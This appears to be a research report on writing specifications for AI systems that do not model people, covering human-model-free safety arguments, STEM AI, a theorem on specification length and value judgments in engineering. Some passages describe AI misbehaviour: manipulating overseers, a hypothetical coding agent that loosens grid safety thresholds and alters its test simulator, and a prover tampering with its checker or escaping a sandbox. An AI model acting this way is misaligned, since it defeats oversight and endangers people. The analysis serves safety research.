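# Writing task specifications for AI systems that do not model people

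## Systems that do not model people, and what their users must write down

A human model, as AI safety researchers use the term, is any part of an AI system that represents what people want, approve of, believe or do. Much research on keeping advanced AI safe depends on human models. The system learns what people seem to want from their ratings, stated preferences or observed behaviour, and pursues that. Developers of a human-model-free system instead build and train it to contain little or no representation of people. A program that learns Go purely by playing against itself comes close, since its training data consist of board positions and results and include nothing about its future users.

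The best-known case for building more such systems is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving a design after a short look. A human model captures the procedures. Their example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to the description of an outcome. A system that reproduces human reasoning also contains a human model, even if its designers had no interest in preferences.

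The definition needs the words "little or no" because hardly any task is free of information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a transcript that Bensinger (2021) posted, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He thought a system's place on the scale depends more on its task than on its training method, with physics low and marketing high. But he agreed with Garrabrant that much more information about people gets in, even in physics, if people give feedback on how a system reasons and not only on its results.

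### Why leave people out

The central worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers could infer which mistakes they tend to make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to what it does. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant was less afraid that a system would drift from modelling people into manipulating them than that overseers looking inside it could not tell which it was doing. He thought it would be far easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Shah mostly accepted the argument for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but he doubted that it holds without limit, since a very capable system with goals of its own would have reason to start learning about the people around it.

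Bugs also do less damage, on this view, when the system holds no information about what people value. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an objective with its sign flipped. A system that then avoids solving puzzles is useless, whereas one that works against human preferences could be dangerous. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a bug of this kind in language models trained on human judgments. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes the model to increase. That error alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same change also reversed a penalty that normally keeps the model close to natural language. The model then wrote fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could produce. The case supports the argument only narrowly, because it took two sign errors at once and the damage was unpleasant text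 from a research model.

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect designs from these systems to be easier to check. If a system doesn't know what looks good to people, a design that looks good to them is better evidence that the design is good. They raise more speculative concerns about systems that do model people, for instance that an outsider could extort one by threatening whatever it has learned to value on people's behalf.

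### The cost that comes with it

Not modeling people makes such a system safer but also harder to use. Its operator, the person or team that writes the task and judges the result, has to turn a wish into a task that is fully specified and independent of human judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant require that people either do this themselves or use tools that also do not model people. Taken literally, this rules out the most obvious tool, a language model that has learned from human writing what people usually mean.

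Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit specifications are fragile, because "there are usually things we care about that get left out". This fragility helps explain why researchers have moved towards indirect specifications, under which the machine does more to work out what its user wants. Kumar and Garrabrant discuss the problem under the label "Do What I Mean", and admit that they cannot see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling people.

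Even with a correct specification, it is still difficult to make a system useful. If a system can prove any theorem or build any object atom by atom, someone still has to use that ability to make the future better. Kumar and Garrabrant see no obvious reason why giving people access to a very powerful system that encodes none of their values would lead to a future in which those values prevail.

Researchers who are not committed to leaving people out of their models describe the same burden. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers supply quantitative guarantees that an AI system stays within a mathematical description of acceptable effects. The paper reports that writing such descriptions is routine in the design of automatic controllers, where an engineer may require that a drone stay inside a safe region. It is harder in more open settings.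 To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, somebody has to formalize "harmful", a word with disputed edge cases, and supply a detailed model of the world in which people act on the advice. The paper ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7. At level 3 people write limited properties that a formal language can express fairly easily, at level 6 they write comprehensive ones with substantial effort, and level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in every context. Level 2 is easier because a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language, but this option is unavailable to an operator whose system has no human model.

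### One request, handled two ways

Suppose a user types "remove duplicates from this list", and the list is [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that this request has two readings. The user may want one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or may want every repeated number removed, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A human programmer would use the context to decide, or ask. A language model chooses a reading by matching the request against patterns in its training data, and typically returns a program that keeps one copy of each number in the original order. Most users probably want that, and get it without mentioning copies or order.

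The system can also guess wrong without anyone noticing. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,304 small programming tasks after rewriting the requirements to make them ambiguous in four different ways. One example again asks for duplicates to be removed, this time with the order preserved, and it still has two readings, so [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] can become either [1, 3, 5] or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Leading models' performance, including GPT-4's, fell by more than 30% on ambiguous requirements. Models often wrote programs that behaved differently for the same requirement, and although they flagged many requirements as ambiguous, they seldom located the ambiguity or resolved it. Some of the drop in performance was unavoidable, since no reader could be sure which meaning the original task had.

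A system that does not model people cannot use knowledge of users' habits to fill gaps in a specification. It searches for any output that meets the stated conditions, and the operator learns from the result what those conditions allow. The table shows a specification for the "one copy of each" reading, built one condition at a time, with [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] as the input.

| Condition added | An output that the conditions so far still allow |
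|---|---|
| No number occurs twice in the output | [7, 9] |
| Every number in the output occurs in the input | the empty list |
| Every number in the input occurs in the output | [4, 3, 2, 1] |
| Numbers keep the order of their first appearance | [1, 2, 3, 4] and nothing else |

Even the word "first" carries weight in the last row. With "last" in its place the answer becomes [1, 3, 2, 4].

Specialists leave such gaps too. Lahiri gives a formal postcondition, a condition that a program's output must satisfy, for the other reading of the request, in which repeated numbers are removed entirely. It requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These clauses rule out the wrong reading, as he intends, but they don't specify the order or forbid repeats in the result, so [4, 4, 3, 1] passes.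 This hardly matters when a language model writes the program, because it would not write one that returns such a list. But a search procedure that finds [4, 4, 3, 1] first would accept it and stop.

Two people can also write down the same intention correctly in different ways. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) contains two specifications, in the proof language Lean, of a task that removes duplicates from a list and sorts the result. One requires a rearrangement of the deduplicated input in nondecreasing order, which relies on an existing definition of "deduplicated". The other requires no duplicates, strictly increasing order and the same members as the input. Both describe the same lists, yet an automatic search failed to prove them equivalent. An operator who checks a specification against a colleague's may likewise be unable to show that the two are equivalent.

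### Objective, constraints and environment model

A specification is everything the operator tells the system about the task. It has three parts. The objective is the quantity that the system must maximize or minimize. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, whatever its score. The environment model is the simulator, equations or assumptions that represent the world. In the list example, the four conditions are constraints, and the objective might be running time, which the system must minimize. The environment model is only the assumption that the items are whole numbers and that equal numbers are duplicates. If the list holds customer records instead, defining duplicates takes most of the work, because the operator has to say whether "A. Smith" and "Anna Smith" at one address are the same person.

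Engineers who use numerical optimizers routinely write this kind of specification. In their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning tell the designer to begin with a description in words, which is often vague, then collect data, and then define the variables the optimizer may change, the objective and the constraints. They warn that an optimizer tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation or the model. If an engineer minimizes the weight of a structure and sets no lower limit on thickness, the optimizer will choose a negative thickness, because that gives a negative weight. Nobody would need to tell a colleague that thickness must be positive. Martins and Ning think a first formulation is unlikely to yield a valid and practical design, and they note that optimization often demands more expertise than conventional design, where engineers can apply their judgment at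 every step.

The distinction between objectives and constraints matters for safety because a system can stop once it has fully satisfied a constraint, whereas an open-ended objective always rewards further improvement. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require that a safety specification be something a system could in principle satisfy in full, to reduce what they call optimisation pressure. Their "world model" corresponds to this report's environment model.

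That third part, the environment model, can still require a model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. An operator could state the objective as total travel time and the constraints as a budget and a list of protected sites, but the environment model would then need figures for who travels where and when, which are a model of what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier could check that a design is safe under all of them. This avoids predicting people, but it rules out designs that would be fine if everyone behaved normally.

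### Where researchers disagree

Garrabrant tentatively thinks operators may be able to write the specifications needed for bounded technical work, such as physics problems that they can restate as mathematics. Shah expects the work of specification to limit what systems that do not model people can do, since a system needs some information about human preferences if people are to like its behaviour. He would accept human models and manage them through oversight. Lahiri represents a third view, that tools can do much of the specification work, with language models drafting formal specifications and users confirming them.

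Garrabrant and Shah disagree less than these positions suggest. Garrabrant called specifying a scientific task as cleanly as the game of Go "super hard", and he gave only a small probability to systems without human models being enough to get humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Shah thought it worthwhile to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales. They disagree mostly about how well people can oversee a system that models them. Shah is fairly optimistic and considers oversight far more likely to succeed than avoiding human models. Garrabrant is not satisfied with any existing plan, so he wants researchers to explore the neglected option of doing without human models. Lahiri's proposal does not concern human-model-free systems, and its language models would violate Kumar and Garrabrant's condition on tools. An operator who adopts it uses a system that models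 people to write the problem down, then a system that does not to solve it.

Nobody has yet tested these positions on the kind of system they concern. The leading general-purpose systems of 2026 learn from vast amounts of human text, and developers deploy them to handle loosely stated requests. According to *Agents as Software* (2026), AI agents, programs that act through software on a user's behalf, interpret ambiguous intent while their own programming remains "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified". Evidence about systems that do not model people has to come from narrower sources, including scientific software such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Shah cited the program as proof that a machine can do superhuman scientific work without modelling people. AlphaFold's specification was unusually easy to write because its developers could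 score predictions against structures that laboratories had already measured.

The other source is the record of people who write formal specifications for optimizers, controllers, program verifiers and proof checkers. None of these systems can infer what its user meant, so the record is direct evidence of how well people write specifications. It is weaker evidence of how much harm an omission would do. A wing optimizer can change only the variables that an engineer has listed, while a more general system would search far more widely, so an omission that did little harm in the optimizer could do much more in the general system.

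## Choosing the task and estimating how much must be specified

The operator first decides which task to give the system, and much of the later work depends on that choice. An operator can ask for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers without mentioning human life, but asking for a good transit system means dealing with how people live, what they can afford and what they would hate to lose. It helps to know roughly where a task lies between these two before writing the specification. Estimating how much the operator will have to write is harder, though a theorem from 2026 gives a lower limit under strong assumptions.

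### Sorting tasks by their references to people

A simple test is to check separately whether the operator can write the objective, the constraints and the environment model without referring to people. The table applies the test to four tasks.

| Task | Objective | Constraints | Environment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof that a checking program accepts | Axioms and rules of inference | None |
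| Predicting a protein's structure | Closeness to the measured positions of the atoms | Chemically possible shapes | Physics and chemistry, or a stock of measured structures |
| Designing a material | Strength, weight and price, with a trade-off that people choose | Limits on toxicity and fire risk, which protect people | Mostly physics, plus how buyers use the product and throw it away |
| Designing a city's transit system | Travel time, comfort, fairness between districts | Budget, protected sites, access for disabled passengers | Who travels where and when, and how that changes once the trains run |

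The order of the rows does not reflect difficulty, since some theorems have gone unproved for centuries, while a city can get by with a mediocre bus map. The first two rows do not involve people. In the third, people supply trade-offs and limits, but an operator can still write these as numbers, and a system given a toxicity limit in milligrams learns almost nothing that would help it deceive anyone. The transit system also needs predictions of how people will behave, which are closer to the psychological knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep out.

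A task's place in the table depends on which parts of the problem the operator gives to the AI. "Design a transit system" belongs in the bottom row. "Given this table of journeys and this list of permitted tracks, find the timetable with the least total travel time" is close to a mathematical puzzle. The timetable still has to serve people, but the operator handles the parts of the problem that concern them by collecting the journeys, choosing the tracks and judging whether the timetable is any good.

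Garrabrant hoped for conversions of this sort in his 2021 conversation with Shah, and could imagine turning the question of how to build a quantum computer into questions in mathematics. For brain scanning, another participant suggested asking for a way to get as much information as possible out of a lump of biochemicals, then added that thermal noise obviously did not count. That is obvious to a person, but a system without human models would record the jitter of every molecule, because most of the information is there.

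### Traces of people in abstract tasks

Even tasks in the top row of the table can carry some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant call this problem "implicit human models", and they expect more information to leak when people have tuned a puzzle to stand in for a human problem. Suppose a delivery firm turns its rounds into a puzzle about thirty points and the travel times between them, with no mention of customers. If the times double between eight and nine in the morning and again at five, they reflect people's working day. Shah and other researchers have studied how a machine could deliberately use such traces to infer people's preferences from the way they have arranged the world.

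The subject of a theorem matters too. A program can check proofs in decision theory like any others, but decision theory is about agents that choose and plan. Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents in general was already worrying, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah would exclude decision theory from a system that is meant to be safe because it lacks the knowledge to plot against anyone. The worry is that a system could work out how to act against whoever is running it without learning that they are human.

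No one has a good way to measure these traces. Garrabrant's intuition was to check something like the mutual information between a system and people, which is how much knowing about one reduces uncertainty about the other. The participant who brought up biochemicals objected that almost anything would fail this check, because people and machines share a physical world, and proposed counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that the right concept probably does not exist yet. For now, the table can only give a rough ranking.

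### Whether the task or the feedback matters more

A system built for a task at the top of the table may still learn a lot about people if its trainers give feedback on its reasoning. Shah thought the task mattered more, but he suggested, using numbers he admitted were made up, that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and raise it in a sales system by 1%. If that is even roughly right, the choice of feedback matters most for the tasks that a system without human models would do, and grading every step of a physics system's working would undo much of the benefit of choosing physics.

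AlphaFold avoids this because its developers scored only its results. Garrabrant accepted the example but doubted that it generalizes far. People know a great deal about how to break a hard problem into parts, and some physics questions may be answerable only by a system that has learned this from them. Shah would bet against anyone training a system to reason well about science in general without having it learn from people, because the system would have to discover reasoning through something like evolution. A system that develops its own way of thinking may also be dangerous because it could be very hard to inspect. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from a system understanding its overseers, and wasn't sure which was worse.

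An operator who gives a theorem to one of today's leading models is using a system trained on human data for a task that doesn't involve people. According to *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025), the data that current generative models learn from includes the standard undergraduate and doctoral curricula. The paper describes an "AlphaMath" trained only on the axioms and inference rules of ZFC, the usual foundation for set theory, as a future possibility.

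### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, includes "STEM AI", a safety plan based on the choice of task. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which are methods for looking inside a model, to make sure that it reasons only about these subjects. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Hubinger wants to leave people out to make manipulation harder.

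Hubinger does not think the restriction is enough by itself. He expects the best possible STEM systems to be hostile in effect, because almost any goal, pursued by a sufficiently capable system, leads to subgoals that conflict with human interests. The sandbox is supposed to prevent this, but a model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still create another model that does not. He thinks developers might be able to fix this by preventing the model from searching internally for ways to achieve goals, or by making sure that any such search looks no further than the immediate step. Leaving out human models might make either condition easier to enforce, since a model that represents agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

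Hubinger sees usefulness as one of the biggest obstacles, because a system confined to scientific problems could have far fewer applications. But he thinks protein folding and nanotechnology are purely scientific problems, and that solving them could bring enormous economic gains and cure major diseases. The people who controlled such a system might also gain a large enough lead to spend heavily on making other kinds of AI safe. STEM AI could not help with that work directly, because making AI do what people want requires thinking about people. It could even make matters worse if it produced technology that made advanced AI easier to build without helping to make it safe. Hubinger suggests aiming the system at inventions that might help, such as whole-brain emulation, but says it is quite unclear whether this would work.

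His two examples need very different amounts of specification. A protein has a shape that a laboratory can measure. Nanotechnology has no existing answer to measure, so somebody has to specify which machines to build, what they must never do, and what should happen to them afterwards. This puts it nearer the bottom of the table than the top. A task can therefore be purely scientific in subject and still require an operator to make many decisions about what people want.

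### Counting bits

Shah's objection to leaving out human models depends on how long that list is. He starts from the very large space of things an AI system could do or pursue. Each bit of information about what people want cuts that space in half, so singling out one of about a million possible goals takes 20 bits (2^20 is 1,048,576), and the real space is vastly larger. On this view, the most useful system is the one that acquires the most bits about what people want and interprets them correctly. A system with many such bits understands people well, and that understanding is a human model. A system with few avoids the problems that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, but its usefulness is limited.

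The system must also interpret its instructions correctly. "Other things being equal, prefer actions with little impact" is a sensible instruction that carries only a few bits, but Shah worries that a system may treat it as a complete description of the goal. The lowest-impact action is usually to do nothing, so such a system would rarely act.

He also noticed that most safety proposals that avoid human models aim only to prevent a system from doing harm, and that making the system useful would reintroduce human models. He saw one possible exception in narrow tools with formal specifications, the subject here, but predicted that these too would reach a limit.

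The argument is strong for a general assistant but weaker for a narrow task, because choosing the task has already ruled out most of the possibilities. A Go program needs the rules of Go and a way to count the score, and knowing more about its users would not make it play better. Some bits about what people want also carry no knowledge of people. For example, the requirement that a bridge carry 40 tonnes specifies what the client wants without describing the client's psychology. The argument still shows that a system needs more bits as its work becomes more varied, and that a system without human models can get them only from its operator.

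### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the problem informally with an Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting the world until a specified outcome occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky.

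If the user forbids explosions, the woman could still fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. Each added prohibition rules out one bad outcome and leaves the others possible. The user wanted her out of the building alive, unburned and not terrified, preferably without a stranger dying, and the value of each of these depends on the others. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Because a brain is finite, the full set of a person's judgments must have a finite description, but that description need not be short.

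In a note added in 2024, he objected to readers who took the story as a claim that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. His claim was about how much information must go into a system's goals. The essay's remedy is a genie that shares all of its user's criteria, which a system that does not model people cannot do. If he is right about every task, the operator cannot specify any of them adequately, so the question is whether some tasks are small enough to be exceptions.

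### A lower bound on the specification

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a theorem that formalizes part of this intuition. In their model, an operator's true preferences give every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome can be an entire future history. The operator cannot write these preferences out in full, and instead supplies a fixed objective that approximates them. The objective is "consequentialist" because it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them, so the theorem does not cover an objective that rewards a system for copying human actions. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and does whatever gives the highest expected score.

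An objective's content can be measured by its mutual information with the true preferences, which is roughly the number of bits it carries about what the operator wants. A 500-bit message cannot convey more than 500 bits of information, so a lower bound on the information needed is also a lower bound on the length of the specification. Irrelevant detail makes the specification longer without adding any of the needed information.

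Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first has an untrained network and knows nothing about the world or its owner's wishes, so it falls over and lies there. The second is superintelligent, knows everything about the world, and rearranges it to suit an arbitrary goal. The theorem is interesting when the second robot does far worse than the first, which they think is the realistic case. They set a safety threshold between the two results and call anything below it catastrophic. Harm of this kind comes from competence, because an incompetent system can't do much damage.

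Theorem 1 gives the least information that the objective must carry if the system is to reach the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here D depends on two numbers. One is the safety threshold, V. The other is a baseline, b, which is the average value that a capable system achieves with the best objective anyone could write while knowing nothing about the operator's wishes, plus half a standard deviation. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and its formula is:

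D = V × log₂(V / b) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V) / (1 − b))

The remaining quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring it about in each environment, averaged over the environments the system might be in.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, the first term of D is 0.5 × log₂(50), or 2.82, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or −0.49, so D is 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome is within reach only one time in 1,000, the objective must carry at least 2,330 bits, or about 290 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. If it is within reach only one time in a billion, the minimum is 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, the size of several hundred novels.

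| Attainability | Bits needed, baseline 0.01 | Bits needed, baseline 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always within reach) | 2.33 | 8.97 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 | 8,970 |
| 1 in a million | 2.33 million | 8.97 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion | 8.97 billion |

The right-hand column shows that the baseline has little effect on the cost. Making the baseline ten thousand times smaller less than quadruples the cost, whereas making attainability a thousand times smaller multiplies it by a thousand.

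A simplified case from Marklund and colleagues shows why. Each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in 1,000, and all the outcomes are dealt at random into 1,000 piles. One pile holds the attainable outcomes, but the operator has to write the objective without knowing which pile it is. The system then picks the outcome in that pile that the objective ranks highest. For the result to be good on average, the operator must supply information about every pile, although the information about 999 of them goes unused. Nothing learned about one pile helps with another, so the total is 1,000 times 2.33 bits. In effect, the operator is writing a contingency plan for which outcome to take next whenever the preferred one is impossible.

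### Testing the assumptions

The inequality has been proved only for a system that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes without restraint. Real systems do neither, and Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitably restrained optimizer can improve on the starting point with an objective that carries very little information. Yudkowsky's device shows how much the assumption of unrestrained maximization matters. If a firefighter would have rescued the mother one time in ten, and an explosion would have thrown her clear one time in a million, then a device that keeps every explosion and only one rescue in a hundred still makes a rescue a thousand times more likely than an explosion. The explosion becomes the more likely outcome only when the device keeps explosions at more than 100,000 times the rate at which it keeps rescues.

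A more doubtful assumption is that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Human preferences are not independent in this way, since someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and values remain independent between cells. The formula is the same, except that p is now the probability that a capable system can reach some outcome in the cell, which can be much higher than the probability that it can reach a particular one.

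Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps very little in practice. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suppose that one record might take terabytes to describe and that a contingency plan would need perhaps millions or billions of them. They expect the multiplier to stay about as large when outcomes are grouped into cells, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the outcomes in a cell are possible or impossible together, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of them.

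This last step is an argument from a special case, and it looks weak. The cell "no blackout this year" contains records with a wet March and records with a dry one. Only one of these sets is possible in a given year, so the outcomes in the cell are not possible or impossible together, and a competent grid operator can almost always reach one of them. Attainability for the whole cell is then close to 1, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The difficulty is now in meeting the other condition, that everything in the cell is equally good. An agent might prevent blackouts by cutting off a hospital to protect the network, or by raising prices until nobody used any electricity. Cells wide enough to reach reliably tend to hold outcomes of very different value, while cells of uniform value may be too narrow to reach. This trade-off is worse for some tasks than for others, and nobody has measured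 it for any real task.

### Which tasks escape the bound

Of these tasks, proving a theorem should need the least specification. Marklund and colleagues do not discuss it, but their formula shows why. To an operator who only wants to know whether a statement is true, one accepted proof is nearly as good as another, so "any proof that the checker accepts" is a wide cell of almost uniform value. If a proof exists and the system is good enough to find it, the cell is attainable with a probability close to 1, and the bound falls to two or three bits. The formal statement of the theorem contains far more information than that, though it may be the wrong statement, which is a separate problem.

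Predicting a protein's structure also needs only a short specification, but for a slightly different reason. The operator wants the molecule's actual shape without knowing what it is. The short rule "match the measurement" determines the value of every possible answer, even for proteins that nobody has studied. The theorem requires a long specification when no short rule can summarize the operator's preferences.

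Both escapes depend on counting the output as the whole outcome. If the outcome is everything that happens in the world while the system works, two accepted proofs may be very different outcomes, because the system found one by thinking and the other by taking over a data centre. The objective gives them the same score. The system might also interfere with the checker, as the coding agent did with its simulator. A short specification is therefore enough only if the system can do nothing except write a proof, and the proof does nothing until somebody reads it. Hubinger's sandbox would not ensure this, since it only limits what a model thinks about. The specification can be short because other people have taken on the work of containment. This is worthwhile if containing a prover is easier than describing everything it must not do. That is surely true for a prover of moderate ability, but no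 theorem shows that it remains true as the prover improves.

The measurable requirements for a new material are also easy to specify, because a few numbers for strength, weight and price cover every candidate. The effects of manufacturing and using it are harder to specify. Some candidates shed harmful dust, need an ore from one unstable country, or cannot go in with the recycling, and an operator who has not thought of these problems will not have ruled them out. General rules can cover many such cases with little effort, as when a single limit on toxicity applies to millions of candidates.

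Short rules help least with the transit system. Suppose a city must settle 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to demolish the old market or run trains all night. The answers take 30 bits to specify. If the right answers depend on which of 1,000 combinations of budget, population growth and fuel price occurs, and no rule connects one combination with another, the operator needs 30,000 bits to cover every case. A firm principle, such as never displacing residents, cuts this sharply because it answers some of the questions in every combination. These figures are invented, and the theorem gives no way to find the real ones, but an operator can make a rough estimate by listing the open questions and asking which have the same answer in every combination.

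Much of the growth in what must be specified comes from having to write the objective before the circumstances are known. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system should keep learning people's preferences while it works, and ask about outcomes it is unsure of. A system designed not to model people cannot do this, but its operator can split the task into stages, for example by specifying a second transit line only after the city has fixed its budget and seen who rides the first.

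## Turning value judgments into objectives and thresholds

Choosing a narrow technical task reduces what the operator has to specify about people, but some value judgments always remain. Even the designer of a steel pressure vessel must decide how much a burst matters compared with using extra steel. Human engineers make many such decisions by habit or copy them from a code of practice, but the operator of a system that does not model people has to write each one into the specification as a number.

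### The safety factor of a steel vessel

Take a long cylinder that holds gas at 2 MPa, about twenty times atmospheric pressure. Its radius is 0.5 m, and its steel has a yield stress of 250 MPa, the stress at which the metal starts to stretch permanently. In a thin-walled cylinder, the pressure produces a stress around the wall equal to pressure × radius / thickness. Engineers keep this stress below the yield stress by a margin called the safety factor, which gives:

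thickness = safety factor × pressure × radius / yield stress

Raising the factor from 1 to 3 thickens the wall from 4 mm to 12 mm and increases the weight of each metre of the vessel from about 99 kg to about 296 kg. Each extra 0.1 adds 0.4 mm of steel and about 10 kg per metre.

Physics determines the wall thickness for a given safety factor, but not the factor itself. If the operator asks only for the lightest vessel whose stress does not exceed the yield stress, the system will return a 4 mm wall that is on the point of stretching permanently at working pressure. The safety margin has to cover weak patches in the steel, a faulty gauge, careless filling and years of corrosion. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that engineers use safe design strategies partly to cope with hazards that have no meaningful probability.

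A safety factor therefore combines an estimate of how far off the calculation may be with a judgment of how bad a failure would be. The same equation applies to two identical vessels, one in an empty desert and the other beside a school, but they may need different safety factors.

### How sure is sure enough

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether value judgments belong inside technical work or only in its use. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because no evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would need to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

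Statisticians make this decision when they choose a significance level. In Rudner's account, a 5% level means being willing to accept a false hypothesis one time in twenty. He quotes a textbook of the time that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels, with "nothing sacred" about them. He also wonders how improbable the Manhattan Project scientists had required an uncontrollable chain reaction to be before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether anyone had consciously framed the question that way.

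The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A strict significance level makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, so regulators protect the public too little. A lax level makes false alarms more likely, so industry pays for unnecessary rules. Only a better experiment can reduce both errors at once, and a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

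The same problem arose when pathologists looked at the rats' livers. Three groups counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, which came from a study published in 1978. The last group, seven specialists working in 1990, settled the disputed slides by majority vote. Pathologists will understate the danger if they call every borderline growth harmless and overstate it if they call them all cancerous. Researchers also had to assume either that dioxin is harmless below some dose or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. Countries that made the first assumption allowed levels about 100 times higher than those allowed by countries that made the second, such as the United States.

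Each of these decisions corresponds to part of a specification. The significance level becomes a threshold in a constraint, the rule for borderline growths becomes part of the definition of what the system measures, and the assumption about low doses goes into the environment model. The rule for borderline growths is probably the easiest to overlook, because it looks like plain measurement.

Douglas argues that values matter only in deciding which error to risk, and are not evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. She also exempts research whose mistakes would hurt nobody, such as the physics of atom beams. That exemption would cover much of the pure mathematics and some of the physics that human-model-free systems might do, but not the vessel. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that the opposing view,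 that science should be free of values, appears to have lost ground since 2000.

### Error rates as numbers

A judgment about how many errors are acceptable can be written as a target error rate and used to set a confidence threshold. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a fast mode for language models that uses this method and answers a question only when the model's confidence passes the threshold. With a target of 5%, one model's fast mode answered 24.5% of the test questions and got 3.9% of those wrong, but with a target of 1% it answered none.

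The strict target failed partly because small error rates are hard to demonstrate. The test needed about 300 groups of accepted answers before even a perfect record could pass, because a process that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 300 successes in a row. By the same reasoning, showing directly that fewer than one vessel in a million will fail would require testing about three million vessels, which helps explain why engineers use safety factors instead.

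An operator can also write down the costs of the two errors and let the threshold follow. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) describes software that decides which products of automated scientific work to release. One weight stands for the cost of releasing an invalid result, and another for the cost of failing to deliver a valid one. If nothing else matters, releasing a result is worthwhile when the probability that it is invalid is below:

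cost of withholding / (cost of withholding + cost of invalid release)

If releasing an invalid result is nine times as bad as withholding a valid one, the software should release any result with less than a 10% chance of being invalid. This threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so the operator does not have to say how bad either is in absolute terms.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to others

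Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that choosing a threshold requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not choose thresholds. They should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user decide what to do about it. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus may be high enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch for everyone makes the wrong decision for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard does not solve the problem, because it is too strict for every less demanding use.

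Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account does not much resemble science as people know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

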